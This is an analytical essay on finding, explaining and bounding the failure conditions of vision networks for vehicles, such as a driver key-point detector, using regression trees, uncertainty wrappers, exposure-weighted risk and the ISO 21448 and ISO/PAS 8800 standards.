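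Naming the features is the harder problem. The researchers showed 1,200 of them to 312 online workers. On average, the workers found more than 800 fairly easy to describe and were fairly confident in their descriptions, but those descriptions didn't always agree. For one feature in this group, taken from pictures of scuba divers, the five descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like".

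In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two trees. All of them could describe the features in at least one tree, and ten could describe them in both. They often spotted features that had nothing to do with the task. One remarked that a feature "looks like a hair detector, should not be used for Seat Belts". They most often proposed collecting more data. The study did not test whether their proposals would have helped.

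*FailSAE* (2026) takes a similar approach to failures of CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When CLIP fails, fewer of the strongest features are specific to the class, and more relate to style or are ambiguous.

The main drawback of IEE is that features learned from images of purses and dogs are unlikely to measure pitch in degrees. A rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.364" also can't be typed into a simulator or given to a photographer as an instruction. The method seems more useful for discovering a condition nobody had thought of, such as visible teeth, which engineers can then add to the table as a column.

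### Estimating the missing conditions

Software can also fill in the table directly. A head-pose estimator can supply roll, pitch and yaw, and a model trained on images paired with text can detect whether a person wears glasses. The tree-growing program then works as before, and its rules use ordinary words.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, measured how well this works. They used CLIP to label photographs along dimensions that safety experts might choose, then searched all conditions and pairs of conditions for groups with high error rates. They tested this on 202,599 celebrity portraits that already had hand-made labels, so they could compare the groups based on CLIP's labels with those based on the hand-made ones. The network they tested correctly recognised that a picture showed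 a person 94.4% of the time. Many failures involved hats, apparently because the network classified the hat instead of the person.

For women with hats, the error rate was 0.69 according to the hand-made labels but only 0.38 according to CLIP's. CLIP put 7,393 photographs in this group, but only 2,947 belonged there according to the hand-made labels, so at most 40% of CLIP's group can have been correct. The network did much better on the rest, which lowered the group's error rate.

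If one knows how often the labels are right, one can undo the dilution. Let $o_1$ be the error rate among photographs labelled as having the condition and $o_0$ the rate among the others. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the shares of these two groups with correct labels. The true error rate under the condition is then

$$\frac{q_0\, o_1 - (1 - q_1)\, o_0}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a network fails on 50% of faces that look down and 5% of the rest. If 70% of the "down" labels and 95% of the other labels are correct, the observed failure rates are 36.5% for faces labeled "down" and 7.25% for the others. The formula gives (0.95 × 0.365 − 0.30 × 0.0725) / 0.65 = 0.50, the true failure rate for faces that look down.

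Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated the shares by checking only 60 photographs per attribute. For women with hats, the correction raised the error rate from 0.38 to 0.61, close to the true 0.69. Across the seven groups they list, the corrected rates were off by about 0.10 on average and the uncorrected ones by 0.16. Six of the seven corrected rates were too high, which the researchers consider safer than too low.

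The formula assumes that the labelling errors and the failures of the tested network are unrelated, but the experiments showed that this isn't always true. A dark or blurred photograph, for example, can cause both. The method also leaves open whether skin colour explains the failures on face 9. Before correction, the worst group was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP judged pale skin so unreliably that the method discarded the group as invalid. CLIP also does worse on pedestrians in street scenes, with their difficult poses and poor light, than on portraits. Anyone who wanted to use its labels on pictures from inside a car would have to check them first.

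Some newer tools use a model to generate explanations instead of labels. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) gives GPT-4o an image on which an object detector failed, overlaid with a map of the detector's attention, and prompts it to suggest what might have caused the failure. In one case, GPT-4o attributed a missed vehicle to "dispersed focus". This is a guess about a single image and is too vague to use as a column in a table. *VISLIX* (2025) involves people more. It finds and describes groups of images on which an object detector performs poorly, and lets experts test groups of their own.

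Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, go further and test the guesses. Their agent proposes an attribute that a network may rely on, generates images with and without it, and compares the network's scores. If the scores don't differ as predicted, the agent revises the guess and tries again, usually for two to four rounds. The team built 130 networks with known dependencies to evaluate the agent. It also found that YOLOv8, an existing detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Testing an attribute this way resembles moving the lamp to test the shadow on face 9, and it gives stronger evidence than a correlation in a table. However, a newly generated face has no true key-point positions, so its normalised error is unknown. For key-points, it would be better to edit only the light in a photograph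 that someone has already marked, since the marks would still be valid.

### What annotation errors do to a threshold

Angles are numbers, so errors in them blur a threshold instead of mixing two groups. Suppose the mean error of a key-point jumps from $a$ to $b$ when the true pitch passes $t$. If the estimated pitch has normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true angles are evenly spread, the mean error at an estimated pitch of $x$ is

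$$a + (b - a)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The jump has become a slope. With a threshold of 18 degrees and a $\sigma$ of 5, most of the rise (from 10% to 90%) is spread between 11.6 and 24.4 degrees. A tree will still tend to cut near 18, but less consistently, and the leaves on either side will look more alike than they should. More photographs would make the position of the cut more certain but would not make the slope any steeper.

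Narrow failure regions are the hardest to find when the image conditions are estimated with error. The worst leaf for key-point 26 was a band of yaw 1.94 degrees wide with a mean error of 0.71, between neighbours at 0.26 and 0.36. If the error in estimated yaw had a $\sigma$ of only 3 degrees, about a quarter of the photographs with an estimated yaw at the centre of the band would have a true yaw inside it. The mean error there would appear to be about 0.41, and a tree might well not separate the band from its neighbours.

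A constant bias is less harmful to the tree but can mislead its reader. If the estimator reports every pitch 3 degrees too low, the tree still finds the right group of photographs, but its threshold is also 3 degrees too low. Anyone who enters that threshold in a simulator will render the wrong postures.

Errors that depend on the photograph are worse. An estimator that returns a pitch of zero whenever it can't find the face would assign zero to the darkest pictures, and the tree might then produce a false rule that the network fails on people who look straight ahead. Computing the head angles from the tested network's key-points creates a similar problem, because a misplaced mouth corner would change both the error and the estimated pitch. The angles should come from a separate estimator or, better, from a depth sensor.

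### Do rules from rendered faces hold for real ones?

The trees of Ul Haq and colleagues provide no evidence about real photographs, because both the network and the trees used only simulated images. A rule about face 9 can't be applied to a photograph until someone finds out which property of that face matters.

SEDE comes closer, because its clusters consist of real failures, but its 500-image tests used only rendered images. The evidence from photographs is indirect. Retraining with images generated from the rules improved all three networks on real photographs more than retraining with random rendered images did. This suggests that the rules are relevant, but the retraining combined images from all of a network's clusters, so it can't confirm any particular rule, let alone a threshold.

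There is also clear evidence that failure rates do not carry over from rendered images to photographs. After training on both kinds of image, the key-point network succeeded on 80% of photographs but only 43% of rendered images. The head-posture networks succeeded on about 51% of photographs and more than 85% of rendered images. The sets contain different faces and postures, so realism alone may not explain the gaps. But a rule that predicts failure in 60% of rendered images doesn't imply a 60% failure rate in a car. The photographs for the head-posture tests all show the same person, so some of the clusters may reflect that one face.

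I expect rules to transfer best to photographs when the failures they describe have a geometric cause. A head turned far enough hides an eye in a photograph just as it does in a simulator. Rules that depend on the edge of a shadow or the texture of skin seem much less likely to transfer, because simulators reproduce these least accurately.

An engineer could partly check a rule without taking new photographs. The public collection behind the head-posture tests includes head angles measured with a depth camera. The engineer could select photographs that satisfy the rule's angle conditions and others just outside them, then compare how often the network fails on each group. The SEDE paper does not report this comparison. The comparison would leave out the light, which nobody recorded, so in a fuller test volunteers would hold the postures under a lamp placed as the rule requires. If the true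 failure rates were 50% inside the rule and 20% outside, about 40 photographs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The photographs should come from as many different people as possible.

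## Using the rules to assess risk

Ul Haq and colleagues suggest several ways to act on a rule without changing the network. Engineers can restrict the system to conditions in which a key-point is reliable, base decisions on other key-points, or design the rest of the system to tolerate errors that no training can remove. They also argue that the network is likely to be safe if its intended conditions match those in which the generated images caused no severe mispredictions. To judge any of these options, an engineer needs to know how often severe mispredictions occur under given conditions and how often those conditions occur in a car, but the published rules include neither number.

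### Keeping pitch below 18.41 degrees

The study's example of a restriction comes from the tree for key-point 26. If an application can keep pitch below 18.41 degrees, the risk for this point falls, because the mean error on face 9 is 0.04 when pitch is below that limit and as high as 0.71 when it is above.

The 0.04 is an average distance, not a probability. Since errors can't be negative, a mean of 0.04 implies only that at most 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%, of the images have an error of 0.05 or more. Finding the actual share requires counting the severe mispredictions in the leaf. The rule also applies only to face 9, so the branches for the other nine faces need the same check.

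A car can't control how its driver tilts their head, so in practice a restriction means that the system ignores key-point 26, or switches itself off, whenever pitch reaches the limit. It therefore has to measure pitch, and the measurement has errors. If these are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, a limit of 18.41 on the *measured* pitch lets through half of the images in which the true pitch is exactly 18.41. A limit of 13.5 would stop 95% of them, but it would also reject many harmless images.

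The bigger problem is that gaze detection is meant to catch people who look down, and people usually lower their heads as well as their eyes to read a phone in their lap. A system that stopped working at 18 degrees would miss much of this behaviour. The same limit might not matter in another application, such as recognising the driver before the car sets off.

### Relying on other key-points

A backup key-point helps only if it is right when the first one is wrong. Suppose two points each fail in 5% of images. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of images. But if all the failures happen in one posture, which makes up 10% of images, each point fails in half the images with that posture. Even if the two points fail independently within the posture, both fail in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of images, ten times as often. If the same shadow causes both failures, the figure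 could approach 5%.

Because all 27 trees use the same four image characteristics, an engineer can take the worst leaf for key-point 26 and look up what the other 26 trees predict for the same postures. The other mouth points are probably poor backups, since they are also among the worst five.

For unavoidable errors, Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that a gaze system disregard key-points in shadow. To tell whether a mouth key-point is in shadow, the system would have to estimate the mouth's position from the other key-points and check the brightness there. Checking only around the predicted position could miss the shadow, because a badly misplaced point may land on a well-lit part of the face.

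### Adding up the risk

The overall probability of a severe misprediction for a key-point is

$$P = \sum_l w_l\, q_l$$

where $w_l$ is the exposure of leaf $l$, meaning how often its conditions occur when the system is in use, and $q_l$ is the share of images under those conditions with an error of at least 0.05. Here is an invented tree with three leaves and three sets of weights:

| Leaf | Severe mispredictions | Exposure, ordinary driver | Exposure, delivery driver | Share of images in a search |
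| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch below 18 | 1% | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Pitch 18 or more, roll -22 or more | 10% | 4.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Pitch 18 or more, roll below -22 | 60% | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
| **All images** | | **1.7%** | **5.3%** | **21.4%** |

For the ordinary driver, the sum is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.045 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.017. The delivery driver, who often looks down at a parcel scanner, has three times the risk with the same network.

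The exposures also determine which leaf matters most. For the ordinary driver, the leaf with the lowest failure rate accounts for 56% of all severe mispredictions, and the worst leaf for only 18%. For the delivery driver, the worst leaf accounts for 57%. Switching the system off at a pitch of 18 would cut the ordinary driver's severe mispredictions from 1.7% to 0.95% of all images, but the system would be off 5% of the time. It would cut the delivery driver's severe mispredictions from 5.3% to 0.8%, but the system would be off a fifth of the time.

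The last column shows the result of treating the search data as if they described driving. A search concentrates on postures that cause errors, so its 21.4% doesn't apply to any driver. Spreading the postures evenly would also give unrealistic exposures, because pitch would be above 18.41 degrees 19% of the time, which seems far too often for someone watching the road.

### Where exposures can come from

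*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* proposes that engineers estimate exposure from their knowledge of the field, for instance by judging how likely it is that a shadow partly covers the face while the head is turned. This is a reasonable first step, but experts tend to think about one condition at a time, and multiplying their estimates can give a badly wrong result. Suppose pitch is at least 18 for 5% of the time and roll is below -22 for 2%. The product is 0.1%, but a driver who reaches for something on the floor tilts the head both ways at once, so the true figure could be as high as 2%. If the failure rate in that leaf is 60%, the leaf contributes between 0.06% and 1.2% to the total.

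Recordings from real cars would show how often drivers adopt each head posture. They take less work to prepare than test images because measuring this exposure requires only the head angles, which a depth sensor can record, so nobody has to mark the key-points. The recordings should cover many drivers, since even a thousand hours of one person would show only that person's habits.

An average over drivers can hide a high risk to some of them. If the network fails 10% of the time on the faces of one driver in ten, and 0.5% of the time on everyone else's, the average failure rate is 1.45%, but the risk to the first group is about seven times that. Averaging over key-points has the same problem. In both cases, the remedy is to report the figure for each group as well as the total.

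Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, assess how well YOLOv12 detects people and vehicles in street scenes. They divide the test images into situations by weather and time of day, estimate the detector's success rate in each, and combine the rates according to how often each situation occurs. The detector found 65.3% of 24,650 people overall. It found 65.0% of those on clear days, 58% of those on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

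The method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation to avoid extreme estimates from a handful of cases. The estimated success rate for fog at dawn or dusk becomes 6/24, or 25%. A truck on a foggy night appeared only once in the data, and the detector missed it, so the estimate there is 1/3 instead of zero. Each estimate has a measure of uncertainty, which shrinks as cases accumulate.

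The weighted total was 65.3%, the same as the pooled figure. This is expected when the weights come from the test images, because weighting each group by its share of the data reproduces the average. The method did give a more realistic uncertainty, which for people was about 21 times the pooled value. The total would change only if the weights came from another source. For a fleet that spent a fifth of its time in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the total would be 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.65, or 57%.

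Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model where the success rate is low and well established, and testing more where the rate looks adequate but the uncertainty is high. They place fog at dawn or dusk in the second group. This seems too lenient, because if the 22 cases are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 45%, which already points to a real weakness.

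They also simulate errors in identifying the situation by moving clear-day results into other groups, which distorts the success rates of small groups most. Moving only 22 typical clear-day cases, about 0.5% of them, into the foggy group would roughly double that group's apparent success rate. Leaves of IEE's trees that few images reach would be just as sensitive to errors in the measured head angles.

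Another difficulty is that the number of situations multiplies with every condition. Dividing each head angle into steps of 10 degrees gives 2,160 combinations for ten faces, and most of these combinations would have little or no data. A regression tree avoids this because it divides the space only where the error changes. IEE's trees have about 17 leaves each.

### An upper bound for each leaf

So far the failure rates $q_l$ have been single numbers. A safety case needs to allow for the true rate being higher than the observed one, and an *uncertainty wrapper* uses a tree to do this. The wrapper is software around a finished network. For each image, it outputs an upper limit on the probability that the network's answer is wrong. The network can be a black box. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) explain how engineers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering build a wrapper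 in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*.

They first list "quality factors", which are understandable conditions that may make an image harder to interpret, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. A sensor or a separate network has to measure each factor while the system is running. They then fit a decision tree that uses these factors to separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones. They set aside the failure rates from the training data and run a new data set, which must be representative of the intended use, through the finished tree. The number of wrong answers in each leaf gives an upper bound on that leaf's failure rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and returns its bound.

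A separate check determines whether the system is still within its intended scope, for example by using GPS to confirm that the car is in Germany. IEE would need a similar check, because a tree grown on pitches up to 30 degrees still returns an answer for a pitch of 50. That pitch satisfies "18.41 or more", but no image in the data supports the answer.

In the study by Gerber and colleagues, the training images covered all kinds of weather evenly so that the tree could learn about rare conditions, while the weather in the calibration images came from ten years of German records. IEE could also use separate data for the two steps, using the search to find the questions and data from cars to set the rates.

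The standard bound for $k$ failures among $n$ independent images is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \alpha$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. In words, it is the failure rate at which so few failures would be just barely believable. With no failures, the solution is $p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, which gives these bounds:

| Images in the leaf, none severe | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
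| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 7.2% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.31% |

A leaf with 40 images, the minimum that Ul Haq and colleagues set, can contain no failures and still have a true failure rate of 7%. If a leaf has three severe mispredictions among 300 images, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.6%.

The confidence level applies to one leaf at a time. In a tree with 17 leaves, the chance that at least one of the 95% bounds is too low can be as high as 58%. To be 95% sure of all 17 bounds, an engineer would need about 99.7% confidence in each, which raises the bound for 300 clean images from 1.0% to 1.9%. For all 27 trees, with about 460 leaves, the required level is about 99.99%. Gerber and colleagues happen to use that level for their single tree.

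Representative data are scarce where they matter most. If a leaf has an exposure of 0.5%, an engineer needs 60,000 representative images to get 300 in that leaf. But the data need to be representative only within each leaf, as long as the exposures come from another source. IEE could ask volunteers to hold the postures of the rare leaf, collect 300 images in those postures, and weight the result by 0.5%. The volunteers and lighting should vary as drivers and lighting do in real use.

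The bounds also assume that the images are independent, but successive frames of a video are not. Three hundred frames cover ten seconds of one driver in one posture, which is closer to a single observation than to 300. Gerber and colleagues kept each simulated sequence whole when they divided the data for calibration and evaluation, but the 400,000 frames still amount to fewer than 400,000 independent trials.

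A distraction warning depends on seconds of video, so one bad frame may do no harm, and the risk has to be estimated over several frames. If three frames each have a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong, but a shadow that spoils one frame will probably spoil the next two as well. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) avoids the multiplication. Its network reads traffic signs, and its wrapper adds factors from the series so far, such as how many frames agree with the current answer and how many different answers have appeared. Adding these factors improved the uncertainty estimates. For key-points, a useful factor might be how far a point jumps between frames, since a mouth can't move far across the face in a thirtieth of a second. This check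 would miss a steady shadow that misplaces the point in the same way in every frame.

Their method of building calibration data is also a good way to estimate exposure. They drew weather and lighting from 2.7 million realistic settings, built from historical weather records and the locations of German streets, and altered their photographs to match. Since each setting combines the conditions of a single place and time, fog and darkness occur together about as often as they do in reality.

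The risk assessment can also take the network's output into account. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) covers a program that classifies cells, and one version uses separate trees for cells that the program assigns to the target type and cells that it doesn't. A key-point network has no categories, but the height of the peak on its heatmap could be used similarly if the supplier makes the heatmaps available.

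For some purposes, it is more useful to know how far off a predicted gaze point may be than whether its error exceeds 0.05. Conformal prediction gives a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability. An engineer could take 300 calibration errors from one leaf and use the 286th smallest as the radius of a circle around the predicted point. If the next image comes from the same conditions, the circle contains the true point with a probability of at least 95%. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared conformal prediction with uncertainty wrappers and found that wrappers gave the most reliable probabilities of error, while a combination of both gave the best prediction sets.

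A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, can also connect conditions with risk. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from a hazard analysis, in which experts work out which conditions could make an automated parking system fail. The network then combines those conditions with the object detector's uncertainty while the car is parking. This method can include conditions that never appeared in the test data, but only if the experts think of them. Rules from a tree could add conditions that the experts missed.

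### Jumps at a threshold

A tree that splits at a pitch of 18.41 puts pitches of 18.3 and 18.5 in different leaves. If the bounds for those leaves are 2% and 40%, a slight head movement or measurement error can change the estimate twentyfold. The bounds can still be correct on average over each leaf, but a gaze system that kept switching key-point 26 on and off would be hard to use.

The obvious remedy is a "soft" tree, which blends the two leaves near the threshold by giving each branch a weight that changes gradually with pitch. Suppose the weight of the upper branch is $1/(1+e^{-(x-18.41)/2})$ at pitch $x$. The estimate is then about 20.5% at 18.3 degrees, 21.4% at 18.5 and 6.5% at 14.4.

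Gerber and colleagues tested five such alternatives on simulated street scenes, using the YOLOv3 detector to find pedestrians up to 25 metres away. A random forest averages many trees with different thresholds. A fuzzy tree gives each image partial membership in neighbouring branches, and a soft tree uses curves like the one above. The other two methods average many fuzzy trees or many soft trees. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Always predicting the overall error rate would score 0.203.

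| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.001 | below 0.000001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Averaged soft trees | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.108 |

Unreliability is the part of the score caused by estimates that don't match the observed error rates, and overconfidence is the part of unreliability caused by estimates that are too low. The alternatives look dangerous on these figures. Gerber and colleagues conclude that softening is a trade-off and that the random forest's slightly better score may not be worth its overconfidence.

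The last two columns are probably misleading, however. The usual calculation puts images with the same estimate $u_g$ into a group $g$ of $n_g$ images with an observed error rate $o_g$, and computes

$$\text{unreliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_g n_g\,(u_g - o_g)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of images. An ordinary tree has few leaves, so its groups are large and $o_g$ is a meaningful rate. A soft tree gives nearly every image its own estimate. Each group then contains one image, $o_g$ is 0 or 1, and the unreliability equals the whole Brier score however good the estimates are. The figures fit this explanation: for the soft tree, the unreliability is 0.16238 and the Brier score is 0.16239. Sorting similar estimates into bands, say 20 of them, would give a fairer comparison.

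The Brier scores don't have this problem, and they favour the ordinary tree over the fuzzy and soft ones. But Gerber and colleagues simplified both methods to keep them readable, allowing only one factor per question in the soft trees, so the original versions might do better. A more basic drawback of blending is that each leaf's bound holds for that leaf as a whole, so a weighted average of two bounds guarantees nothing about the images near the threshold. Anyone who softens a tree should check the result on new representative data.

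*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (Smits, 2026) puts a zone of uncertainty around each threshold. Images inside a zone get a blended prediction and a warning flag, while the rest go through the tree as usual. The ideal zone width depends on the loss from a confident wrong answer, $c_w$, and the loss from a flagged answer, $c_u$. The tree should flag an image whenever the chance of a wrong prediction exceeds $c_u / c_w$. If ignoring a key-point is a tenth as bad for IEE as trusting a wrong one, the tree should flag every case with more than a 10% chance of error.

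In practice nobody knows that chance exactly, so Smits estimates the width in five ways. One method resamples the images at a question and measures how much the best threshold moves. On 71 public data sets, all five methods made the unflagged predictions significantly more accurate than those of an ordinary tree. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the flags remove the hardest cases. The improvement can also be small. On mammography data, flagging 10.8% of cases raised accuracy on the rest by 0.71 percentage points. These tests used classification trees on tables of data, and the idea still needs to be tested on the errors of a vision network.

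For gaze detection, a flag seems more useful than a smoother risk estimate, because the system can respond to a flag by falling back on another key-point. The error may also really jump, for example when the edge of a shadow reaches the mouth, and a gradual curve would then understate the risk on one side of the jump and overstate it on the other.

### What the safety standards ask for

Such rules fit into a framework that carmakers already have. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. A network that misplaces a mouth in shadow has no such fault but isn't good enough under those conditions, which is a functional insufficiency in the standard's terms. The specific conditions of a scenario that lead to the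 hazard are called *triggering conditions*. They can include foreseeable misuse. One of the standard's examples is a driver who stops paying attention while partial automation is on, which IEE's system should detect.

ISO 21448 requires companies to identify possible functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and to estimate whether the system's response to them is acceptable. If it isn't, the measures include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over authority. These measures closely match the uses that Ul Haq and colleagues suggest. Companies must also set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, evaluate that risk for both known and unknown scenarios, and keep watching for problems once the cars are on the road.

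A regression tree is most useful for the identification step. For example, the rule "pitch of at least 18.41 and roll below -22.31, on face 9" is a candidate triggering condition that engineers can test directly. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* also links its own rules to this step, citing the relevant chapter in an earlier version of the standard. A tree can also supply part of the risk estimate for known scenarios if the leaf bounds come from representative data and the exposures come from real cars.

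The tree can't determine whether the risk is acceptable. That depends on what the gaze system does with the misplaced point, whether the driver is distracted at that moment, and how bad a missed warning would be. The 1.7% rate is per image and doesn't measure how often accidents happen. The tree is also little help with unknown scenarios, because it can only identify recorded characteristics as triggering conditions, and the light that caused the shadow on face 9 wasn't recorded.

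ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends this framework to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. It focuses on the argument that the AI part is safe enough and leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the vehicle level. Its topics include defining the range of inputs more precisely, limiting "output insufficiencies", choosing metrics and thresholds, and basing a safety analysis on test results. A tree can help with each of these, for example by showing where the range of inputs should end or which key-points need a stricter limit.

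The specification also covers collecting data from the field and re-evaluating the safety argument periodically. For a tree, this would mean recounting the exposures as drivers' habits change, and recalculating the leaf bounds after every network update, because the old bounds were calculated for the previous network.

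## Using the rules to choose new images for testing and training

When the risk in a leaf is too high to accept, engineers can render more images that satisfy its rule, either to study the failure or to train the network. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest doing this for key-point 26. They expect new images of face 9 with pitch of at least 18.41 and roll below -22.31 to produce large errors, and they think adding such images to the training data would improve the network. The evidence that the network fails on images drawn from a rule is much stronger than the evidence that training on them helps.

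### New images drawn from a rule

The rules from SEDE, which recreates failing photographs in a simulator, passed this test in 25 of 26 cases. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, had run a similar test on a network that finds cars in road scenes. They described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language built for this purpose. A Scenic program gives a range for each characteristic of a scene, such as 5 to 20 metres for a car's distance from the camera, and sets conditions that every scene must meet. The program draws scenes at random and discards any that break a condition, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V then renders the rest. Researchers can add a rule about failures directly to the program as an extra condition.

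Kim and colleagues wrote programs for four situations:

- Scene 1: a car juts out across a striped traffic island.
- Scene 2: one car partly hides another at a T-junction.
- Scene 3: three cars merge into the camera's lane, at a spot where the rising sun causes glare.
- Scene 4: the nearest of four cars suddenly changes lanes while another strays over the middle line.

For each scene they rendered 950 images to learn rules from and another 950 to test them. They counted an image as correct if its F1 score was above 0.8, where

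$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of cars found, false detections and cars missed. This score can hide a single bad output, just as an average over key-points can. In scene 4, a detector that finds three of the four cars scores 6/7, or 0.86, so the image counts as correct even if the missing car is the one cutting in.

They then added the rules for failure to the original programs and rendered 500 new images from each refined program. The table gives the share of images on which the detector failed.

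| Scene | Original program | Plain decision tree | Plain anchor | Best rule from any method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34.7% | 70.3% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 27.7% | 41.8% | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 50.6% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 37.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% |

With 500 images, the standard error of each rate is at most about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain these increases. Picking the best of several methods after seeing the results exaggerates the figures in the last column by at most a few points.

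The rules can also correct an engineer's expectations. In scene 1, the detector failed most often when the other car was close (within 8.84 metres) and of one particular model. It did well when the car was more than about 11 metres away.

### Anchors and trees

An anchor is a rule built around one example. The algorithm starts from a single scene $x$, such as one where the detector failed, and looks for a few of its characteristics that are enough to fix the prediction. If $f$ is the model to be explained, a rule $A$ that $x$ satisfies is an anchor when

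$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big) \geq \tau$$

for a high threshold $\tau$. In other words, the other characteristics can change freely and the prediction will nearly always stay the same.

Finding an anchor takes many predictions, and rendering an image for each would have been too slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict from the scene's characteristics whether the detector would fail, and searched for anchors for the forest's predictions. The high threshold applies to the forest's predictions, not the detector's, so an anchor in scene 4 could lead to failure in only 57.3% of new images.

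Anchors beat the plain trees on failures in three of the four scenes. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a tree divides the whole space and has to find cuts that separate many failures from many successes at once, while an anchor only has to describe the surroundings of one failure. Anchors therefore suit rare failures scattered over several small regions.

Trees did better at describing successes, which are common and cover large regions. Kim and colleagues compared the rules by F1 score, which here combines how often a rule is right with how many of the successes it covers. The best tree scored between 0.63 and 0.78 in each scene and the best anchor between 0.30 and 0.52. (Anchors still produced the rules that were most often right in scenes 1 and 3, but those rules covered fewer of the successes.)

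The team also tried to improve both methods with information from inside the detector. They looked for patterns of active neurons that went with correct or incorrect results, and used these patterns to split each label into two before learning the rules. This generally helped with successes but was unreliable with failures, because the patterns matched at most 27.6% of the failures. In scene 4, for example, the tree's failure rate fell from 37.5% to 9.9%, slightly below the original program's.

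Scene 2 was the exception for anchors. The game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera, although the Scenic program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. There was no way to remove the pedestrians or record where they were, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect this spoiled the anchors. IEE's table also lacked the light that shaded face 9, but the head angles could partly stand in for it, while nothing could stand in for pedestrians who appeared at random.

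### How narrow a rule can be

The anchor for scene 4 requires a particular model for each of three cars and sets limits on three colour values. Each model is one of 14, and the colour limits admit 26%, 33% and 18% of their ranges. Since all the programs used uniform distributions, the rule's share of the scenes is

$$\frac{1}{14^3} \times 0.26 \times 0.33 \times 0.18 \approx 0.0000056$$

or about one scene in 180,000. Among 950 images, the expected number that satisfy it is 0.005, so the rule probably rests on the one failure from which the algorithm started. It covers about 0.003% of the detector's failures in this scene.

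Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they applied the failure rules to their 950 test images. The rules missed nearly all the failures, and in some cases every one. Such a rule is useful for producing failures, but it covers so few of them that training only on images drawn from it would leave almost all the others uncorrected.

Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. The best rule for *success* in scene 4 lists eight models for the nearest car, and the model in the failure rule is not among them. That model alone might account for most of the failures, whatever the colours. An engineer could test this by dropping each of the six conditions in turn and rendering 500 images for each shortened rule. If the failure rate stays near 57%, the rule doesn't need the dropped condition.

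IEE's trees are less prone to this because each rule is normally based on dozens of images. The region Ul Haq and colleagues propose for new images is also sensibly broad. It leaves out yaw, so it combines all three bad leaves for key-point 26 and doesn't depend on the doubtful band between 17.06 and 19 degrees. It covers 0.25% of the space, about 30 times as much as that band.

### What IEE changed

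Ul Haq and colleagues did not retrain the network on images from their rules. They leave designing a good retraining strategy and measuring its effect to future work.

During development, the researchers applied their method to earlier versions of the network, and the results led IEE to add training images from a wider range of 3D faces. IEE also doubled the number of hidden layers, which the researchers say was meant to increase accuracy "drastically". They don't give the accuracy before and after either change, so readers can't tell how much each one helped. Neither change tests the regression trees, since adding a wider range of faces is different from adding the postures and faces specified in a particular rule.

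The published rules describe the network after these improvements, so the remaining failures may be harder to fix than the earlier ones. Ul Haq and colleagues still expect retraining to help, now that the network is large enough.

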